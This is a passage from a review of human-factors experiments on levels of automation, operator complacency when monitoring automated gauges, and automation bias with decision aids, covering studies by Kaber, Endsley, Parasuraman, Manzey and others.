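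Some functions become less automated as the level number rises. From level 7 to level 8, the computer takes over selecting, but the person regains a share in generating. From level 3 to level 4, the person regains a share in implementing. An average over the intermediate levels could therefore hide effects that cancel each other out.

The taxonomy is more useful for comparing pairs of levels that differ in a single function. Batch Processing and Decision Support differ only in who generates options, and Decision Support and Blended Decision Making differ only in who selects one. If people do better at one level of such a pair, the change in who performs that function is the likely reason.

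### Clearing targets from a screen

The experiment used a simplified model of jobs such as air traffic control, in which people must divide their attention among several tasks under time pressure. Boxes of different colours and sizes moved at different speeds towards a deadline at the centre of the screen. Participants earned rewards for eliminating boxes and were penalised for boxes that reached the deadline, or "expired". Partly eliminating a box earned nothing. Nobody could eliminate every box, so participants needed a strategy for choosing which to let expire.

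Suppose a large box is about to expire and two small ones are further out. A participant has to notice where the boxes are (monitoring), think of possible orders for tackling them (generating), choose one (selecting) and then work on the boxes (implementing). Under Batch Processing, she lines up the boxes in her chosen order and the computer eliminates them. Under Rigid System, she can choose only from orders the computer proposes.

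Thirty university students took part in four ten-minute trials. In two of the trials, the automation failed three times at random intervals, and the student had to clear targets by hand for one minute. In the other two trials, the experimenters froze the simulation three times and asked SAGAT questions.

Kaber and Endsley's 1997 paper and the 1999 paper appear to describe the same experiment. Both have thirty participants, the same levels of automation and several automation failures, and the 1997 paper cites the 1999 paper as under review. Their agreement is therefore not a replication, although they focus on different results.

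### Which levels worked best while the automation worked

Students dealt with the most targets when the computer helped only with implementing. Kaber and Endsley report that Action Support and Batch Processing did considerably better than Manual Control on this measure, and also better than levels at which the computer helped with generating or selecting. This makes sense if clicking was the bottleneck, since the task had far more boxes than a person could clear by hand.

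According to the 1999 paper, performance was significantly worse when the person and computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. In the 1997 account, students dealt with fewer targets at all four levels of automation that used joint generation than at Action Support and Batch Processing.

Kaber and Endsley suggested that generating options may have overloaded the students. That can't be the whole explanation, because at Action Support and Batch Processing the students generated every option themselves and did best. The extra load more likely came from comparing their own plans with the computer's. A student who has already decided to clear the small red box first, and then sees a list headed by the large blue one, has to work out whether the list reflects something she missed. She can skip this step when there is only one source of plans. Weighing percentages had also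 slowed decisions in the 1993 expert-system study.

Whether the person or the computer selected the option made little difference to performance. Performance did not differ significantly among Decision Support, where the person selects, Blended Decision Making, where the person and computer share the choice, and Automated Decision Making, where the computer selects. It was also similar under Rigid System and Supervisory Control, which again differ only in who selects. Perhaps choosing was quick once the options were on the screen. A small experiment can also miss a modest difference, so these results don't show that who selects is irrelevant.

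The ranking changes if one counts expired targets. Manual Control had the most, and Rigid System and Automated Decision Making had the fewest. Automated Decision Making includes joint generation, which reduced the number of targets students dealt with but did not, at this level, stop them from catching the urgent ones. Kaber and Endsley also credited joint planning at the upper-intermediate levels with reducing overlooked tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the 1999 conclusion that joint generation degraded performance. For a designer who cares about throughput, the results favour Action Support or Batch Processing. In a refinery, where one neglected alarm may do more harm than a dozen slow adjustments, the number of expired targets seems the better guide.

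### Recovering when the automation stopped

The 1999 paper concludes that people benefit most from automated implementation, but only under normal conditions. It also concludes that taking the person out of implementation harms recovery if the automation fails.

A student who has been clearing boxes herself, with some help, only has to continue with less help. A student who has been leaving the clearing to the computer has to switch activities, find out which boxes are partly done and start on one. She has also had less practice at clearing boxes during the session, the same confound that makes the delay in the navigation experiment hard to interpret.

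Kaber and Endsley's more detailed account points to another cause. In it, students took longer to regain control and then dealt with fewer targets by hand at two levels, Batch Processing and Automated Decision Making. Both let students queue up targets in advance. Kaber and Endsley thought that students who were planning ahead paid too little attention to the present, including the computer's recent failure.

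Queuing fits the pattern of slow recovery better than implementing. The computer also implements alone at Decision Support, Blended Decision Making, Rigid System, Supervisory Control and Full Automation. If that were enough to slow recovery, students should have recovered badly at all of these levels too, yet Kaber and Endsley single out only the two with queues. The two explanations call for different designs. If implementing matters, the operator has to keep doing some of the work by hand, whereas for queuing it might be enough to limit how far ahead she can plan, or to interrupt her planning with an alarm when the computer stops.

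An alarm would help a student only to notice the failure, and time to recovery probably includes both noticing it and taking over. She could spend some of that time still adding to her queue, unaware that it was no longer being processed. The number of targets she then cleared by hand is a somewhat purer measure of return-to-manual performance, although a late start also leaves her less of the minute in which to clear them.

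As in the tracking experiments, the failures were frequent enough for students to expect them, so recovery from a rare failure might be much slower at any of these levels.

Among the levels that Kaber and Endsley discuss, Action Support raised output about as much as any other and kept the person clearing targets one at a time. An experiment on combat flying, *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), also supports leaving the last step to the person. Pilots flew manually, with partial automation or with full automation. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot controlled the weapon release. Tracking error was highest under manual control, and pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The monitoring task measured alertness while the automation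 was running, so it supports the recovery result only indirectly.

### Better awareness with less to decide

The SAGAT results ran counter to the case for intermediate levels. Significant differences appeared only on the comprehension questions, which covered which targets had priority and how much of the work was complete. Students understood the situation better at Blended Decision Making, Automated Decision Making, Supervisory Control and Full Automation than at the other aided levels or when working entirely by hand. These are the four levels at which the person does not have to select an option alone, and at two of them the computer also generates all the options.

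In the navigation experiment full automation had gone with the poorest comprehension. Here it was among the best levels.

Workload may explain the reversal. The 1999 paper reports that workload was lower when the computer did the selecting, and Kaber and Endsley thought that students who had to plan, select and monitor had too little time to take in the targets. A route problem has only a few figures to compare, but in the target task the boxes keep moving while the student compares them. Letting the computer choose could therefore reduce a person's understanding of a slow task, but give her more time to understand a fast one.

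This explanation came after the results, and the two experiments also differed in their questions, displays and levels of automation. An experimenter could easily test it by slowing the boxes down and seeing whether the advantage of automated selecting disappears. If the advantage remained, it would count against passive processing as a general account, because the students who decided least would have understood most even with time to spare.

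Students at the Automated Decision Making level had some of the best comprehension scores but some of the worst recoveries. This is a counterexample to any simple version of the link Endsley and Kiris had drawn between poor awareness and slow decisions after a failure. A person may know which boxes matter and still be focused on a queue that no longer works. The experimenters also measured awareness and recovery in separate trials, so nobody knows what a given student understood when her automation stopped.

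A designer therefore can't substitute a SAGAT score taken during normal operation for a takeover test. The awareness advantage also brought little benefit while the automation worked, since automating the selection improved performance only slightly in the 1999 paper.

### Handing the task back and forth

In the experiment just described, the automation stayed on until a failure interrupted it. Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, combined the levels of automation with adaptive automation, which ran for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. At 40% of a ten-minute session, for example, the computer would help for four minutes and the person would work alone for six. The experiment also included fully manual and fully automated control for comparison. Participants also had to monitor a separate gauge.

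Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, probably describes the same experiment, because the designs are very similar. The experiment in the dissertation had thirty participants and used the Batch Processing, Shared Control, Blended Decision Making, Supervisory Control and Full Automation levels of automation.

The level of automation, meaning which functions the computer took over, mainly determined how well people cleared targets and how aware they were. The schedule, meaning how much of the time the automation ran, mainly affected how much work they felt they were doing and how well they watched the gauge. They watched the gauge better when the automation ran for more of the time, presumably because they had attention to spare.

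That gauge result is the opposite of the combat flying result, in which people monitored more slowly under full automation than under partial automation. Both findings can be right, because increasing the time spent under automation is different from raising its level. But they show that people whose attention is freed don't necessarily use it to monitor another instrument. The gauge also had nothing to do with the automation, so a good score on it is weak evidence that people would have noticed the computer making a mistake.

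Low-level automation produced the best performance on the main task, and the dissertation identifies Batch Processing as the best level overall. Intermediate levels produced the highest awareness, but without better performance or lower workload. In the earlier experiment, higher awareness had accompanied lower workload. If the intermediate levels raised awareness here without reducing workload, spare time cannot be the only reason that sharing a task helps people understand it.

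Batch Processing gave the best overall performance of the levels of automation, and the longest automated periods gave the best results of the schedules, but Batch Processing did not perform best with the longest periods. A designer would therefore have to test levels and schedules together, because testing them separately could lead to a poor combination.

### Do the experiments agree on which levels preserve awareness?

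They agree on only one level, Blended Decision Making. The table sorts the levels by the function that the computer takes over or shares. The "intermediate" levels of the 2004 paper are assumed to be Shared Control and Blended Decision Making, which are intermediate in the taxonomy.

| What the computer does besides monitoring | Levels | Comprehension, ten-level experiment | Awareness, adaptive experiment | Recovery, ten-level experiment |
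|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with or takes over implementing | Action Support, Batch Processing | Lower | Lower (Batch Processing) | Poor at Batch Processing |
| Also generates options, and the person selects | Shared Control, Decision Support, Rigid System | Lower | Higher (Shared Control) | Not among the levels named as poor |
| Also shares the selecting | Blended Decision Making | Higher | Higher | Not among the levels named as poor |
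| Selects alone | Automated Decision Making, Supervisory Control, Full Automation | Higher | Lower (Supervisory Control, Full Automation) | Poor at Automated Decision Making |

The disagreement at the bottom of the table matters most for the out-of-the-loop problem because it concerns Supervisory Control and Full Automation, the levels closest to passive monitoring. They were among the best levels for comprehension in one experiment but fell behind the intermediate levels in the other. The second task, watching a gauge, may have contributed to this difference. People who had nothing to decide could use their free time to study the boxes when there was nothing else to look at, but they may have watched the gauge instead when there was one.

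Batch Processing had the most consistent results of any level, with high output and comparatively low awareness in both experiments. In the ten-level experiment, students also recovered poorly from it. The level is roughly like a pilot setting a heading and an altitude and letting the aircraft fly them.

Blended Decision Making therefore has the strongest evidence for preserving awareness, but its advantage is narrow. Students using it in the ten-level experiment dealt with fewer targets than students using Action Support. Action Support looked best for recovery but left students with poorer comprehension. These results support keeping a person involved somewhere, but they don't identify a single intermediate level that does well on every measure. The later pooled analysis supports the broader conclusion that every level has drawbacks.

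### How much thirty students can show

Thirty students is a small sample for comparing ten levels of automation. If each student completed only the four trials described, 60 trials included failures, about six per level. With three failures per trial, the recovery results for each level would rest on about 18 minutes of manual control, and one or two unusually quick students could move a level several places up the ranking. Kaber and Endsley's 1997 account also reports which differences were statistically significant but not their size, so it is hard to tell a large gap from one that barely passed the test.

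Ten levels of automation make 45 pairs. The experimenters measured targets dealt with, targets expired, recovery time, targets dealt with by hand after a failure, three kinds of awareness, and workload. Comparing every pair on all eight measures would take 360 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 18 would be significant even if the levels made no difference.

Researchers can reduce false alarms by using a conservative procedure to compare levels. Kaber's plan for the MD-11 study specified one, Tukey's test, for use once an overall effect had appeared. Such corrections make small real differences easier to miss, which is a serious drawback with so few trials per level. The broad patterns, such as the benefit of help with implementing, are more reliable than the exact position of any one level because several levels show them.

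Using students matters most for the workload results, because they had just learned the task and so planning and selecting took effort. An experienced controller recognises many situations at a glance, and might be able to check a computer's proposals against her own without falling behind. Joint generation could then be harmless or even useful. But an expert with firm habits may find a computer's different plan more disruptive than a student does.

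Kaber and Endsley nevertheless expected the benefits to carry over to smelters, refineries and nuclear plants. Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) studied level of automation with telerobots, which a person operates from a distance, instead of coloured boxes, and again looked at performance, awareness and workload. In the NASA report, Kaber planned to have private pilots from around Starkville, Mississippi, fly the simulated MD-11 through a re-creation of the Cali flight, with a late change of runway. Airline pilots were to fly other scenarios later, since they would already know what went wrong at Cali.

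### Kaber's later doubts

Two decades after the target experiment, Kaber himself questioned how well the levels predict what people do, in an article that opened a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some of the criticisms the article discussed, including that the levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome.

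In their reply, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning recount his concern that individual experiments show inconsistent trends. He also thought that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, where trust and teamwork matter too. He wrote that the theory has little to offer designers if the observations can't be connected to it.

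Part of the inconsistency may come from the labels, since two experiments could use the same name for levels that give people quite different work. In the target task, Decision Support means the computer proposes options alongside the person. In Kaber's MD-11 plan, it means the pilot programs a flight plan, and what the computer proposes is less obvious.

Kaber defended levels of automation as handy and the best guidance available to designers, but asked for more detailed versions that describe how people respond at each level, both normally and when something goes wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the concept itself may be faulty. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) still recommended using the original taxonomy at the earliest stage of design to identify feasible ways of dividing the work, and suggested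 later adding data from systems in use.

Dividing the levels more finely would help if the present ones group together arrangements that affect people differently, as the results on queuing suggest. But it would also require more data. Splitting each of the ten levels in two would raise the number of pairs of levels to compare from 45 to 190, and thirty students were already a small sample for ten levels.

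## Engine monitoring in flight-task batteries

Automation in aircraft includes monitoring as well as steering and planning. A warning system checks the engine readings, and the pilot is supposed to catch whatever it misses. Experimenters study this arrangement by having people watch a set of gauges either alone or with a computer that also monitors the gauges. Everyone sees the same gauges and reports faults with the same keys, so the feel of a control or the choice of an action can't explain why some people notice fewer faults. The most likely explanation is that they give the gauges less attention.

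Most of this work uses the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (Comstock and Arnegard, 1992), a NASA program that runs several simplified flight tasks on one screen. It records performance on each task separately and can pause to show workload rating scales. It includes a radio task, which the main experiments on complacency left out.

In the first of the three remaining tasks, the participant uses a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window. In the second, she keeps the fuel in two main tanks at a set level by switching on pumps from several supply tanks. The pumps run at different rates, and occasionally one fails for a minute. The third task has four gauges showing temperature and pressure. Each pointer wavers constantly, normally around the middle of its scale, but around a point to one side when there is a fault.

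### Constant and varying reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 participants in total. The first, already described in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), had 24 participants aged 19 to 43, who did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand while a computer monitored the gauges.

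Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. When the computer detected one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press the key for that gauge. If the participant also missed the fault, it ended after ten seconds.

The experimenters varied how many faults the computer missed, and whether that number stayed the same from block to block.

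| Condition | Faults missed by the computer in each block | Total over the first ten blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability (87.5%) | 2 | 20 |
| Constant, low reliability (56.25%) | 7 | 70 |
| Variable, starting low | 7, 2, 7, 2 and so on | 45 |
| Variable, starting high | 2, 7, 2, 7 and so on | 45 |

Each participant practised all three tasks by hand for ten minutes and then completed four 30-minute sessions of three blocks each. For the last two blocks, the experimenters turned off the automation, leaving the participant to handle all 16 faults in each block.

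The researchers expected constant reliability to produce more complacency than variable reliability. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", a fixed attitude that people form when they first meet something and that hardens with repeated exposure to it in the same form. A participant whose computer always performed about equally well would form an opinion of it early and stop checking. If its performance kept changing, she would have reason to keep an open mind.

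The results fitted this prediction. Both groups had detected most faults during manual practice. Their detection rates did not differ significantly in the first automated block, but did in each of the next 11. After the fourth block, the variable group was detecting over 80% of the faults that the automation missed, while the constant group's rate stayed low. According to the 1993 paper, the difference became substantial after about 20 minutes, at the end of the second block.

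The variable group doesn't seem to have gained this advantage by neglecting something else. Its tracking and fuel management were no worse than the constant group's, and its response times were about the same. It also didn't have more faults to practise on. The automation missed just as many for the constant group, averaged over that group's two halves, and the half with seven missed faults in every block did no better than the half with two.

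The last 20 minutes give the cleanest comparison, because everyone then had the same gauges, the same number of faults and no automated help. The constant group improved but did not catch up with the variable group. Unless the groups happened to differ from the start, their different earlier experience of the automation must have affected how they monitored.

The combined performance of person and computer can hide this problem until the automation stops. If the computer catches 87.5% of faults and the person catches 80% of the rest, together they catch 97.5%. A person who catches only 40% of the rest (an invented figure) still brings the total to 92.5%. Once the computer stops, the first person catches 80% of all faults and the second catches 40%.

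The experiment is less informative about how much reliability itself matters. If the groups were equal in size, each half of the constant group had about six people, too few to rule out a sizeable difference between high and low reliability. When the automation missed only two faults in a block, a person's detection rate for that block could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency might limit performance after a total failure even with automation that is 99% to 100% reliable, but they did not test automation that reliable.

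The drop from manual practice to automated monitoring is also harder to interpret than the difference between the groups. During practice, the experimenters asked participants to give the three tasks equal attention. For automated monitoring, they told participants to focus on tracking and fuel because the computer would monitor the gauges, although participants still had to catch anything it missed. The change in instructions may therefore account for some of the drop. It can't explain why the constant group did worse than the variable group, since both received the same instructions.

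### When the gauges are the only task

The second 1993 experiment had 16 participants, by subtraction, who had only the gauges to monitor. They detected the computer's misses very efficiently, and equally well whether its reliability was constant or variable.

People monitored the gauges poorly only when they also had tracking and fuel to manage, so the gauges were not too hard to read, and having a computer watch them was not enough by itself to cause the problem. This suggests that people were attending to the tasks that needed constant action, rather than losing alertness from having nothing to do. If boredom were the main cause, the people with only the gauges should have done worst.

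Detection was near the maximum, which left little room for a difference to appear. Subtler faults might have revealed an effect of reliability even with a single task. Faults were also frequent, with one occurring somewhere on the gauges about every 40 seconds on average, so the result doesn't contradict Bainbridge's claim that people cannot keep watch for long on a source where very little happens.

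The contrast may also explain an earlier null result. In 1989, Thackray and Touchstone tested people on a simulated air traffic control task with and without a computer aid and did not find clear evidence of complacency. Their participants had no second task competing with the radar display. But the two studies also differed in their displays, the faults they presented and how often the automation failed, so the number of tasks is only one possible reason for the different outcomes.

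In the tracking experiments described earlier, monitors did worse than people who were steering, even when the monitors had nothing else to do. Competing tasks don't explain that result, and the feel of the stick doesn't explain the results with the gauges. The out-of-the-loop problem therefore seems to have at least two separate causes, and giving monitors less to do would address only one of them.

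### Rarer failures

A real engine-monitoring system that missed one fault in eight would not stay in service. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, studied automation that failed only once. Fewer people detected the failure when they also had to do tracking and fuel-management tasks than when they only monitored the gauges, and fewer detected it late in a 30-minute session than early.

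The first result agrees with the 1993 experiments, and the second suggests that time on watch matters too. Complacency and declining alertness both predict that people will miss more as a session goes on, so the decline in detection is not evidence for one over the other. The design also produces little data, since each participant either catches the failure or misses it. An experimenter needs many participants to measure a detection rate precisely, and cannot tell whether someone who missed the failure would usually have caught it.

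Bailey and Scerbo (2007) extended this approach to three sessions. Their participants performed a manual flying task while monitoring several simulated aircraft displays, and one measure was whether they detected a single automation failure. The paper's two studies also covered reliability, monitoring complexity, trust and experience with the system. Later researchers cite the paper as evidence that trust affects how people monitor.

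The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects both experts and novices and that simple practice cannot overcome it. In the 1993 experiment, participants became complacent despite ten minutes of manual practice beforehand.

### Looking less, or looking without noticing

The tracking task usually sits in the centre of the screen and the gauges off to the side, so people might miss faults simply because they have to look away from the tracking to see them. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, moved the gauges to the centre. Monitoring was still poor when the automation's reliability was constant and better when it varied, repeating the main result of 1993.

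The experiment shows that putting the gauges in a better position is not enough to solve the problem. It does not show whether people looked at the gauges and failed to take them in, or didn't look at them at all. If the joystick task moved to the side, people's eyes may have followed it, even with the gauges in the centre of the screen.

Eye tracking can help show why a participant missed a fault. If her eyes never reach the faulty gauge during the ten seconds the fault lasts, she missed it because she didn't look. If she looks at the gauge but presses nothing, she either didn't notice the change or didn't recognise it as a fault. This second case is harder to interpret in this battery because the pointers are always moving. A shifted pointer may briefly pass through a normal position, so even an attentive glance could fail to reveal the fault.

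A person who rarely looks at the gauges might benefit from a reminder to check them, while one who looks at them but misses faults might need a display that makes faults stand out more, or a reason to think about what she sees.

### How often should someone check?

Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed fault is not by itself evidence of complacency. A person with several things to watch can't look at all of them at once, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears. To call a person complacent, an experimenter has to know how often the task requires checking and show that the person checked less often than an ideal observer would have.

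A simplified version of the gauge task shows how this works. Suppose each missed fault lasts ten seconds, one glance always reveals it, and the participant glances at regular intervals of T seconds. If T is 10, she catches everything, and if T is 20, she catches half. Let V be the value of catching a fault, c the cost of a glance in worse tracking, and λ the number of faults per second that get past the computer. For intervals of ten seconds or more, her net gain per second is

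(10λV − c)/T

If 10λV is greater than c, the gain rises as T gets shorter, so she should glance every ten seconds. Glancing more often adds effort without catching anything more. If 10λV is less than c, she should ignore the gauges.

If the computer misses two faults every ten minutes, looking is worthwhile only if catching a fault is worth more than 30 glances. If it misses seven, the threshold falls to about nine. Someone who thinks a fault is worth 20 glances should therefore watch the less reliable computer closely and ignore the more reliable one. Her detection rate with the reliable computer would be very low, even though she was doing what the ideal observer does. Parasuraman and his colleagues told participants what to do but did not specify how much missed faults or poor tracking mattered, so nobody can tell whether each participant was above or below the threshold.

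The 1993 design offers a partial reply. The variable group caught more faults without any measurable loss in tracking or fuel management. If the extra checking interfered so little with those tasks, the constant group could have done it too, which suggests that the constant group was checking too little. But a small experiment can fail to detect a small loss in performance. The argument also assumes that the groups differed in how often they looked, which detection rates alone cannot establish.

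Bagheri and Jamieson took up the challenge in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They calculated the best way to divide attention in a multi-task flight simulation and a penalty for departing from it. The best strategy was the same regardless of how reliable the automation was. The same is true in the simplified example above for anyone who thinks a fault is worth more than 30 glances.

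Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to previously reported data and found that people using constant, highly reliable automation had the less efficient pattern of monitoring. This supports the view that these people divided their attention poorly. But their monitoring became more efficient over time. If they had been growing complacent as they learned to trust the computer, it should have become less efficient. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor performance.

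Alternatively, participants may begin with a bad strategy and slowly improve it. Someone told to concentrate on two tasks and monitor a third has to work out how often to check it, and she has few chances to learn this if the computer rarely misses anything. Complacency could still be involved if she trusted the automation too much from the start, perhaps because of the instructions. It would then be an initial assumption rather than a habit that grows during the session, which is what Langer's idea had suggested.

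The experiments therefore establish the poor detection of faults more firmly than its cause. The cause matters to a designer because the remedy may depend on it. Warning people against complacency makes sense if they trust the computer too much. If they don't know how often to look, training them to check at set intervals may work better.

### Handing the gauges back

Varying the computer's reliability improved monitoring, but no designer would deliberately make an engine monitor less reliable. Temporarily returning the gauges to manual control could have a similar effect without adding faults. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this over three 30-minute sessions.

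In the middle of the second session, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes before the computer resumed, which the experimenters call model-based allocation. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly had to take over, which they call performance-based allocation. A comparison group kept the automation throughout.

All the groups detected few automation failures during the first 40 minutes. Afterwards, both groups that had temporarily done the gauge task manually detected significantly more. The performance-based method seems preferable in principle because it interrupts only the people who need it, but it requires a system that can measure how well someone is monitoring. In the laboratory, the computer has a record of every fault it has let through. A real system would already have reported any fault it had detected, so it would have to insert artificial faults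 or use an indirect measure such as eye movements.

The experiment doesn't show why the manual period helped. It may have got people back into the habit of looking at the gauges. It also let them see how often faults occur, since they had to deal with every one themselves. And it broke up a long stretch of the same work. A group that spent the ten minutes on something unrelated would help separate the effect of the break from the other two explanations. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) reproduces the benefit of returning control with a simulation of learning.

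A remedy that switches tasks between automatic and manual control could create a new problem if people struggle each time they resume manual work. Parasuraman and colleagues had looked for this problem in the other study in their 1992 report. Three groups of six people did all three battery tasks by hand for ten minutes, had one task automated for the next ten, and then did all three by hand again. They repeated this cycle four times. A fourth group of six never had automation.

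Returning to manual control produced no lasting loss in performance. While a task was automated, people generally did better at the others, although the improvement in fuel management was not statistically significant. These benefits tended to shrink with practice. With only six people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest loss. Ten minutes of automation may also be too short to cause one, which the experimenters acknowledged by asking what would happen over longer cycles.

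The experimenters also had the automation make occasional small errors, such as letting the tracking target drift slowly, and asked participants after some blocks what they had noticed. Participants reported 50% of the errors in tracking, 40% in gauge monitoring and 25% in fuel management. These figures reflect memory as well as attention, because a participant could notice a drifting target and forget it by the end of the block.

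More recent work with the battery examines how handovers should happen. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 24 US Army aviators completed four sessions with a system that adjusted the automation according to a model of their workload. Handovers were voluntary in some sessions and imposed by the system in others. The display either explained what the automation was doing and why, or gave no explanation.

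Voluntary handovers preserved comprehension of the situation much better and reduced pilots' over-monitoring of automated tasks. Like Moray and Inagaki, Vogl and colleagues treat checking too often as an error too, because it takes attention from other work. The explanatory display made system monitoring worse and, contrary to their expectation, raised workload. This may be because explanations of the automation's decisions gave the pilots more to read.

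The experiment had no condition in which pilots monitored the gauges by hand throughout, so it doesn't repeat the 1993 comparison. Its results suggest a problem for performance-based allocation, which takes the decision away from the pilot. A pilot who has stopped checking the gauges is unlikely to ask for them back, but forcing the handover may leave her with a poorer understanding of the situation.

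## Experiments in which a decision aid fails or is withdrawn

In the gauge-monitoring experiments, the computer failed by not reporting a fault. A decision aid diagnoses a problem or recommends a response, so it can also give wrong advice, or stop working and leave the user with none.

Giving users wrong advice tests failure detection, because wrong advice looks like good advice on the screen and users have to compare it with other evidence to catch the mistake. Removing the advice tests return-to-manual performance, because users notice the loss at once.

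In 1996, Mosier and Skitka introduced the term automation bias for the tendency to let a computer's advice replace a proper look at the evidence. A biased user might never look for contrary evidence, or might find it and follow the advice anyway. Psychologists call following wrong advice a commission error.

Aids also differ in their degree of automation. If the lumberjack tradeoff holds, both kinds of failure should do more harm when the aid also carries out its advice than when it only gives a diagnosis.

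### A life-support system with three kinds of help

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* reports the most detailed evidence, from two experiments in Berlin. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system automatically kept oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits until a part such as a valve or sensor broke.

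When an alarm came on, the student had to work out which of nine possible malfunctions had caused it and send the matching repair order. The repair took a minute, during which the student or the automation had to control the affected subsystem. If the order was wrong, the alarm stayed on and any manual control continued. Students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

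Students had to click on a reading to see it, and it stayed visible for ten seconds. The experimenters could therefore tell from the computer's log what each student had looked at before accepting a diagnosis. They also worked out in advance which readings a student needed to confirm each diagnosis, which gave them the standard of adequate checking that Moray and Inagaki had asked for.

The first experiment had 56 students in four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid throughout. Another had an aid that diagnosed the fault. The third group's aid also listed the actions to take, and the fourth group's aid also carried out those actions once the student confirmed them. All the students trained for one long session and passed a test. The experimenters told those with an aid that it was very reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis.

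The next day, everyone worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. They all worked by hand in the first and last blocks. In the three blocks between, the aids gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one for an extra fault. The experiment therefore tested the effects of both wrong advice and lost advice against a manual group.

While the aids worked, students with an aid diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with 91% for the manual group. Students whose aid also carried out the repair took 20.9 seconds on average to identify a fault, and the other aided students took about 28. This difference is odd, because all three aids gave the same diagnosis at the same moment. Students with the most automated aid seem to have accepted the diagnosis sooner.

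### Following a wrong diagnosis

Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis of a fault. Only one of the 14 students working by hand got that fault wrong, so the aid misled people who could probably have found the answer alone.

The lumberjack tradeoff predicts more of these errors with more automation, but the results don't show this. In groups of 14 students, six followed the aid that only diagnosed, seven followed the aid that also listed actions, and five followed the aid that carried them out. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

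Even with these errors, the averages over the 19 faults with an aid work out at about 98% correct, well above the manual group's 91%. If students went on following wrong diagnoses at the same rate, the aid could be wrong about one fault in five before they would do better without it. This calculation counts every misdiagnosis as equally bad, so it would be a poor guide if the aid failed mainly on rare and dangerous faults, where a wrong repair does the most harm.

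Most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis were still checking. Students with an aid opened over 90% of the readings they needed, and that share hardly changed over the two hours. They opened fewer of the useful but inessential readings, which Manzey and colleagues regard as a sensible way to save effort. For the most complicated faults, where a student had to try out a control action to tell two possible causes apart, the group with the most automated aid skipped more of the check than the other groups did.

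Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who missed it had looked at the numbers without taking them in.

### Testing whether people saw what they looked at

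The second experiment tested this with 88 new students and only the most automated aid. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had checked and what those readings were.

Eleven students accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings, four had opened them but could not correctly report what they had seen, and one could report the contradiction but had followed the aid anyway. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, 73 could report all the necessary readings.

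This supports the idea that people can check information without taking it in. But the evidence comes from four students, who were questioned after they had made their decision. Three of them reported a normal nitrogen flow, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when the flow was low. They may have read the number carelessly, or read it, forgotten it and reported what the diagnosis led them to expect.

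The experimenters also varied the students' experience with the aid before the critical failure. Half saw the aid fail once at the start of the session. In each half, some students then received five correct diagnoses and others received 20. The table shows how many accepted the final wrong diagnosis.

| Earlier experience | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Had never seen the aid fail | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
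| Had seen it fail once | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

The 44 students who saw the aid fail early made two errors, compared with nine among the other 44. Their trust fell sharply after the failure and took most of the session to recover, but they did not check less as it returned. They opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% in the other group. Both groups had heard a warning that the aid could be wrong, so seeing it fail evidently had an effect beyond that of the warning. A training course could easily include a staged failure.

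Errors, however, did not differ significantly between students who had received 20 correct diagnoses from the aid and those who had received five. This result does not support the idea that trouble-free use steadily makes people careless, though two hours may be too short for that to happen.

How often people follow wrong advice in this kind of task varies widely. Manzey and colleagues cite rates of 21% and 75% from two earlier studies with a similar life-support simulation, so the 43% in their first experiment doesn't show how often people do so in general.

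### Tired people checked more carefully

In a related experiment, 32 engineering students used the same simulator twice, a week apart. One session was during the day, and the other began at four in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. Half the students had the aid that only diagnosed, and half had the one that also carried out the repair. Both aids gave a wrong diagnosis near the end of the second session, which was during the day for half the students and at night for the other half.

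Seven of the 16 students who met it by day accepted it, but only one of the 16 who met it at night did. Students at night also opened more of the necessary readings (97% compared with 92%) and took about three seconds longer over each check, although the researchers had thought that tired people might rely on the aid to save effort. The students seem to have made up for being tired by taking more care, but they responded more slowly to the icon and rated the work as more effortful.

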